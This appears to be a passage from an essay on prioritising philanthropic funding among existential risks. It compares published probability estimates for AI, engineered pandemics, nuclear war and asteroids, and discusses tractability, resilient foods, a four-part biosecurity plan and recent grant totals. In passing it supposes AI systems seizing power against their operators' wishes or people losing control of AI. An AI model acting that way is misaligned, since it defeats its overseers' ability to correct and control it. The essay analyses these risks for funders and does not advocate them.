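Ord's 2020 table, which includes the AI and engineered pandemic figures used earlier, also gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next hundred years, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of one from asteroids and comets.

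Aird (2020) collected many such estimates in a database. One set comes from attendees of a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. Another comes from James Fodor, who replied to Ord with far lower figures for AI and pandemics. Fodor asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously, since he offered them mainly to show how much he disagreed.

A more elaborate exercise, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament brought together experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. There were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in groups, typically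 spending dozens of hours on the task. The plan was for the two camps to converge, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) gives a newer figure, the average forecast on the prediction website Metaculus as of March 2026. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave 80,000 Hours his estimate of biological risk in August 2025.

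| Who and when | What they estimated | Total | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 17% | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Conference attendees, 2008 (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 19% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
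| Fodor, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI, or extinction from pandemics, within 100 years | – | 0.05% | 0.0002% | – |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 (mean) | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% | about 3% | – | – |
| Snyder-Beattie, August 2025 | Biological catastrophe that threatens human survival, within our lifetimes | – | – | 1–3% | – |

The tournament's figures for engineered pandemics come from a separate survey, because the organisers worried that discussing the subject in the main tournament might spread dangerous information.

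The rows don't all give the probability of the same event. Someone who expects AI to take power permanently without killing everyone would give a higher number for existential catastrophe than for extinction. The figures also depend on the method of averaging. In July 2019, the median Metaculus forecast of the chance that nobody would be alive in 2100 was 1 per cent, but the mean was 8 per cent, because a few very high answers raise a mean and hardly affect a median. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's estimates, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

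*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord doesn't say exactly which catastrophes his 1 in 10 estimate for "unaligned AI" covers. It might cover only systems that seize power against their operators' wishes, or also obedient systems that a malicious group uses. A donor who funds alignment research needs an estimate for the first kind alone.

### How much more tractable would the smaller risks have to be?

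On Ord's figures, the odds of an AI catastrophe are 1 to 9 and the odds of an engineered pandemic are 1 to 29. To match AI work under the break-even rule, pandemic work must remove about 3.2 times as large a share of its risk per dollar. The factor is 111 for nuclear war and about 111,000 for asteroids.

Suppose, as an invented example, that $10 million would remove 0.01 per cent of the AI risk. To do as much good, the same money would have to remove about 0.032 per cent of the pandemic risk or 1.1 per cent of the nuclear risk. An asteroid project would have to remove 11 times the whole asteroid risk, which is impossible.

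Other estimates give very different factors:

| Estimates | Advantage pandemic work needs over AI work | Advantage nuclear work needs over AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3.2 times | 111 times |
| Conference attendees | 2.6 times | 5.2 times |
| Tournament experts | 3.1 times | 5.6 times |
| Tournament superforecasters | 38 times | 5.2 times |
| Fodor | 250 times | – |

The superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe about 26 times lower than Ord did, and Fodor put it 200 times lower. Yet their figures favour AI work over pandemic work much more strongly than Ord's do, because their estimates of pandemic risk are lower than his by even larger factors. A donor who hears that fears about AI are exaggerated should therefore ask what the same person thinks about pandemics before she moves any money.

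For nuclear war, by contrast, using the superforecasters' estimates instead of Ord's reduces the advantage that nuclear work needs from 111 times to about 5. Their estimate for nuclear war is close to his, but their estimate for AI is much lower.

A pandemic project ten times as tractable as the best AI project would be the better choice on the first three sets of estimates and the worse one on the last two. A nuclear project with the same advantage would be better on every set that covers nuclear war except Ord's.

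Ord says each of his estimates could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. If the AI risk is a third of his figure and the pandemic risk is three times his, pandemic work needs only 0.3 times the tractability of AI work. If the errors go the other way, it needs 38 times as much. So even someone who trusts Ord's judgement cannot tell from his table which of the two should come first.

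### Can anyone trust these numbers?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable for governments to use. The blogger titotal gives part of the reason in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers can estimate the risk of a very deadly terrorist attack by extending the trend from smaller ones, although this method becomes unreliable for the most extreme attacks. There have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people fear.

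Ranking risks by uncertain estimates also favours those that have been overestimated. Suppose two risks each have a true probability of 1 per cent, and each estimate is equally likely to be double or half that. A donor who picks the risk with the higher estimate then has a 75 per cent chance of picking one that has been overestimated. The bias grows with longer lists and larger errors. It probably affects AI more than asteroids, since astronomers can check their estimates against craters and known orbits.

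The remedy is to move uncertain estimates closer to what one would expect of an ordinary risk, moving the most uncertain ones furthest. That would reduce AI's lead in most of the sets above, though nobody knows by how much. Estimates for engineered pandemics would need correcting too, for the same reason.

None of this is a reason for the donor to ignore the estimates. If she splits her money evenly because she distrusts every forecast, she is acting as though the next dollar would do equal good in each field, which is just as uncertain as the forecasts. Governments can partly avoid the problem by choosing measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were tiny, such as vaccines that also work against ordinary epidemics. A donor who cares mainly about existential risk has fewer such options, but she can use the estimates to see which facts would change her choice. For pandemics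 and AI, it is often most useful to find out what a particular project would achieve.

### Asteroids and the fourteen-cent life

Asteroid detection is the clearest example of successful work on an existential risk. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill estimated that efforts in the 1980s and 1990s to find potentially lethal asteroids cost an average of fourteen cents for each life saved in expectation. Thorstad, who reports this figure, compares it with the cost of saving a life with bed nets, which is about $5,000. On these numbers, looking for asteroids was about 36,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets.

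Thorstad notes that most objections to work on the distant future do little to offset a gap of that size. Someone who values future lives less, or dislikes gambles with a small chance of success, might still find it hard to reject an offer to save a life for fourteen cents. Thorstad therefore questions the calculations themselves, partly because they often ignore background risk.

His objection could matter a great deal here. Suppose, for illustration, that the fourteen-cent figure assumed that preventing an impact would secure a million years for humanity, or 10,000 centuries. If other dangers have a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity in every century, preventing the impact secures only about five centuries on average, and the cost rises 2,000-fold to $280 a life, which is still cheaper than bed nets. With a total risk of 1 per cent a century, the cost would be $14.

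The figure also describes past work. Detection was cheap because asteroids follow predictable paths. Once astronomers find an asteroid and measure its orbit, they can usually tell whether it will hit Earth in the next hundred years. Nearly all will miss, so a survey can remove most of the estimated risk without anyone deflecting an asteroid. By 2011 NASA had found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across.

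If a survey finds 90 per cent of the dangerous objects and shows that they will all miss Earth, finding the rest can achieve at most a ninth as much as the survey did. The remaining objects are also harder to find. On Ord's figures, removing all the remaining asteroid risk would do as much good as cutting the AI risk by one part in 111,000. The success of past asteroid work is therefore not a reason to give it the next grant.

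Asteroids are also unusual in that independent estimates of the risk agree. Aird reports that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance of an impact permanently ending civilisation within a century at 0.00013 per cent. Ord's figure is 0.0001 per cent. By contrast, Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for synthetic biology is about 33,000 times lower than Ord's for engineered pandemics.

### Emergency food compared with AI safety

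*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few studies to compare two kinds of work on existential risk directly. It compares AI safety with preparing to produce foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms. After a large nuclear war, smoke could block the sun and ruin harvests for years. If people could quickly produce these foods, fewer would starve and civilisation would be less likely to collapse for good.

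The study used Monte Carlo models. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, such as the chance of nuclear war or the effect of a research programme, and calculates which option does more good. It repeats this many times and counts how often each option comes out better. With inputs taken partly from a survey of researchers, resilient foods were more cost-effective than AI safety in about 98 per cent of runs for the next dollar spent on them, and in about 84 per cent for the 100 millionth dollar, when the best opportunities would already have been taken.

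These percentages measure how often food work does more good than AI work, but not how much more. Suppose a food grant does 2 units of good in every case, while an AI grant does 1 unit in 84 per cent of cases and 20 units in the rest. The food grant does more good 84 per cent of the time, but the AI grant does about 4 units on average, twice as much. A donor who wants to maximise expected value therefore needs the averages.

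The inputs matter even more. Aird's database includes a 2018 model by Denkenberger in which full-scale nuclear war reduces the expected value of the long-term future by about 0.29 per cent a year. That estimate relied on a survey of 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, including Denkenberger himself. Sandberg's version of the model gives 0.051 per cent a year. Over a century, these rates add up to losses of about 25 and 5 per cent, compared with the 0.1 per cent that Ord gives for nuclear war. Ord's figure therefore implies a much smaller benefit from emergency food than either version of the model does.

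Denkenberger and one of his co-authors belong to ALLFED, an organisation that works on resilient foods. This is a reason to want estimates from people with no stake in the answer, though it doesn't make their model wrong.

*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* looks at preparations for a collapse of industry or the electricity supply, for example after a solar storm. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues were 50 to 88 per cent confident that spending about $40 million on such preparations would be more cost-effective than spending it on AI safety. They also say that AI safety is more important and should receive more money in total. These views are compatible because the first $40 million in an almost empty field may do more good than another $40 million in a larger one.

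Since then, AI safety has attracted far more money. If returns are logarithmic, a sixfold increase in a field's annual budget cuts the value of its next dollar to a sixth. That strengthens the case for emergency food, unless people have also become more worried about AI or found better ways to reduce the danger.

### Is biosecurity the more tractable large risk?

Snyder-Beattie worked at an institute in Oxford where most people focused on AI, but he chose biology. He told 80,000 Hours that biological risk was very tractable and extremely neglected, with fewer than 100 people working full-time on strategies that covered the worst cases. He also thought the risk from AI was at most ten times as important.

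The last claim depends on how dangerous AI is. He used a 30 per cent chance of extinction from AI as an example, and his own estimate for biology was 1 to 3 per cent. By the break-even rule, biological work would need to be between 14 and 42 times as tractable per dollar as AI work, a larger gap than he suggested. If the AI risk is 10 per cent, the factor falls to between 3.6 and 11, which roughly fits his description.

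He argues that biological risk is tractable because a pathogen has to get into people's bodies. An attacker has a large advantage if defenders need a separate vaccine for each virus. The United States spent over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine, while a researcher made the related horsepox virus for about $100,000, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. But no virus, however cleverly designed, can get through a wall or a good enough filter. His later post, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, attributes more than 95 per cent of the risk to attacks that target humans and under 5 per cent to attacks on agriculture.

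His plan, set out in *The Four Pillars* in October 2025, has four parts:

- **Protective equipment.** Reusable rubber masks, called elastomeric respirators, filter out about 99 per cent of particles. They keep for 20 years, and a person can wear one for six months without changing the filters. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear them, only about one particle in 10,000 gets through.
- **Protected buildings.** People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, so they need clean air indoors. Filters help, as does propylene glycol, a chemical used in stage fog that damages many pathogens.
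- **Detection.** Monitoring has to find a new pathogen before it has spread widely, even if nobody knows in advance what to look for.
- **Medical treatment.** The other three measures buy time for scientists to develop vaccines and drugs.

Snyder-Beattie's team believes this could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. If the biological risk is 2 per cent and the AI risk is 10 per cent, halving the biological risk does as much good as a relative cut of about 9 per cent in the AI risk. If the AI risk is 30 per cent, the equivalent relative cut is 2.4 per cent.

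The cost is uncertain. Snyder-Beattie suggests that a philanthropist could protect Norway with masks for about $50 million, or roughly $9 a person. At that price, protecting everyone on Earth would cost about $73 billion, or $365 billion over a century if governments replaced the masks every 20 years. In 2017 he and Piers Millett assumed that $250 billion would reduce biological risk by 1 per cent. If $365 billion could halve it, each dollar would reduce the risk about 34 times as much as they assumed.

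Thorstad's corrected costs for that programme would fall in proportion, so his range of $35,000 to $100,000 per year of life would become about $1,000 to $2,900. On the highest estimate of the biological risk, the cost would be $7 to $29, well below his benchmark for global health charities. If the total risk were 1 per cent a century instead of 20, all these costs would be 20 times lower.

However, $9 a person would not pay for the whole plan, and the claim that the plan would halve the risk is its promoters' judgement. *The Four Pillars* calls the plan a hypothesis. In the interview, Rob Wiblin objected that people had good disposable masks during the COVID-19 pandemic and still failed to stop it. Snyder-Beattie answered that there were too few masks, and that COVID was deadly enough to do great harm but not to make people do whatever was necessary. That is plausible, but no country has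 tested the plan against a worse disease.

The four parts also depend on one another. HIV spread for decades before doctors identified it, and it usually takes years to cause serious illness. If an airborne virus behaved like that, most people might be infected before anyone started wearing a mask. Suppose masks would save humanity in 80 per cent of cases if people were warned in time, but detection would provide that warning only half the time. The masks would then save humanity in 40 per cent of cases. Better detection could double that figure, so a donor shouldn't judge a mask project without checking who is funding detection.

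When Snyder-Beattie gave the interview, most of his programme's budget went to prevention, including screening of DNA orders and safeguards on AI models. Mirror bacteria are a striking example of a tractable risk from this work. Some scientists had hoped to build these bacteria, which would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, so they could infect people, animals and plants across the world. After studying the danger, most of those scientists now oppose building them. Snyder-Beattie thinks this has cut the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria from 1 or 2 per cent to about 0.25 per cent.

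These are one person's guesses, and he also described the reduction as only a factor of two to four, which doesn't quite match them. But if he is roughly right, a small group of researchers removed about a percentage point of existential risk, mainly by persuading their colleagues. As with asteroids, much of that opportunity is now gone. The next step is harder because scientists must agree on which earlier stages of the research to avoid, many of which have legitimate uses.

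So biosecurity probably offers better-defined projects than AI safety, and a donor can check whether a mask works far more easily than whether an alignment technique will control a superintelligence. It is still unclear whether biosecurity reduces risk more per dollar, because nobody has a comparable estimate of how much of the AI risk a given sum would remove.

### How organisations have chosen

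80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would focus on helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence go well. Its case for putting AI first is in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*. Coefficient Giving has kept funding both AI safety and biosecurity. The figures below come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 post by Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen.

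| Year | AI safety, security and building the field | Biosecurity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 to 1 |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far | Not yet comparable |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation, Resolution, was about as large as all the biosecurity grants it had made that year combined. From 2024 to 2025, though, spending on both fields roughly doubled, so the ratio between them barely changed.

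Under the rule from the earlier section, if the two problems are equally solvable, total spending on each should be proportional to its odds. On Ord's figures, AI should receive 3.2 times as much as pandemics, so if it receives 5.4 times as much, the next dollar would do about 1.7 times as much good in biosecurity. On the superforecasters' figures, AI should receive 38 times as much, and the next dollar would do about seven times as much good in AI. If the biological risk is 2 per cent and the AI risk is 10 per cent, a ratio of 5.4 is almost exactly right.

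Coefficient Giving doesn't say that it uses this rule, which in any case applies to everyone's combined spending. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that, among other funders, Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. Governments spend far more than philanthropists on preparing for disease, but mostly for ordinary outbreaks. The Trump administration has proposed cutting many US biodefence programmes, which would make biosecurity more neglected but could also make it less tractable, if philanthropists need government agencies to buy and distribute what they develop.

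The reasons people give for these choices fall into different categories:

| Choice | Reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours puts AI first | Advanced AI could transform society and cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Scale |
| | Only a few thousand people work on its most important dangers | Neglectedness |
| | There are promising ways to help | Tractability |
| | AI could plausibly match people at most valuable mental work within a decade | Timing |
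| Coefficient Giving expands its AI work | Transformative AI may arrive within a few years | Timing |
| | New donors may soon bring much more money, and organisations need time to grow before they can use it | Timing |
| | It is finding more projects worth funding | Tractability |
| Snyder-Beattie works on biosecurity | AI is at most about ten times as important | Scale |
| | Physical defences could work against any pathogen | Tractability |
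| | Fewer than 100 people work full-time on the worst cases | Neglectedness |

80,000 Hours counts everyone who works on the most important dangers from AI, while Snyder-Beattie counts only people whose strategies would cover the very worst pandemics. This difference in scope is part of the reason biosecurity looks about 30 times as neglected as AI (taking "a few thousand" to mean 3,000). The gap would be smaller if the AI count included only people who work on controlling superintelligence.

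Only some reasons for spending soon favour one risk over another. If AI may become dangerous within a few years, safety research has to happen before then, which is a reason to fund it now. The expected arrival of new donors is a reason to spend sooner in every field, and Coefficient Giving gives it as a reason for increasing its grants for global health and farm animals as well. It therefore doesn't show that AI should receive a larger share.

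Short timelines can also be a reason to work on biosecurity, since AI may increase biological risk. Coefficient Giving cited that risk in its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals. Snyder-Beattie hoped to put his four defences in place within about two and a half years. He said that even a 10 per cent chance of AI speeding up the development of biological weapons would justify a sprint.

### Should AI funders pay for work on pandemics and nuclear war?

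The 2023 essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* argues that Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, should widen its work on AI. If people develop artificial general intelligence by 2070, the essay estimates a 5.7 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe in which people lose control of AI, and a 6.0 per cent chance of one in which AI contributes in some other way, for example by making a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

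The calculation starts with 2023 forecasts from Metaculus, whose users gave a 38 per cent chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 46 per cent chance that AI would be responsible if one did. Multiplying these gives about a 17 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100. The essay then divides this by 65 per cent, its estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, to get a 26 per cent chance of such a catastrophe if that kind of AI is built.

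It then divides these catastrophes by how intense competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one AI system or several dominate, and whether they are aligned. For each combination, it gives guesses for how often people would lose control and how often humanity would recover. People lose control in only 35 per cent of the catastrophes, but humanity is less likely to recover from those, so catastrophes with and without loss of control contribute almost equally to existential risk.

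The near-equality is fragile because the essay uses single guesses instead of ranges and says there was too little time to test them thoroughly. It also counts some disasters as unrecoverable if humanity has less than a 50% chance of returning to its former condition within a thousand years, a much weaker standard than permanent loss.

Even if the two risks were exactly equal, that would settle only the question of scale. The essay recommends giving leaders more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and setting stricter rules on using AI for research that could produce a weapon, but it doesn't estimate how much either would achieve for a given amount of money.

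Its better argument is that Open Philanthropy already had experts on both AI and biosecurity, so it was unusually well placed to work on dangers that involve both. By 2025 the foundation was funding safeguards to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. Such a grant can reduce a risk that falls under both budget headings, so comparing "AI" with "biosecurity" would miss half of its value.

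The people making such grants may now be scarcer than the money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on what it can do, and that it will keep rejecting some good proposals to concentrate on its most important ones. An individual donor who knows one of these fields well may therefore do more good by finding a project the foundation hasn't had time to examine than by adding to its largest grants, whichever risk she chooses.
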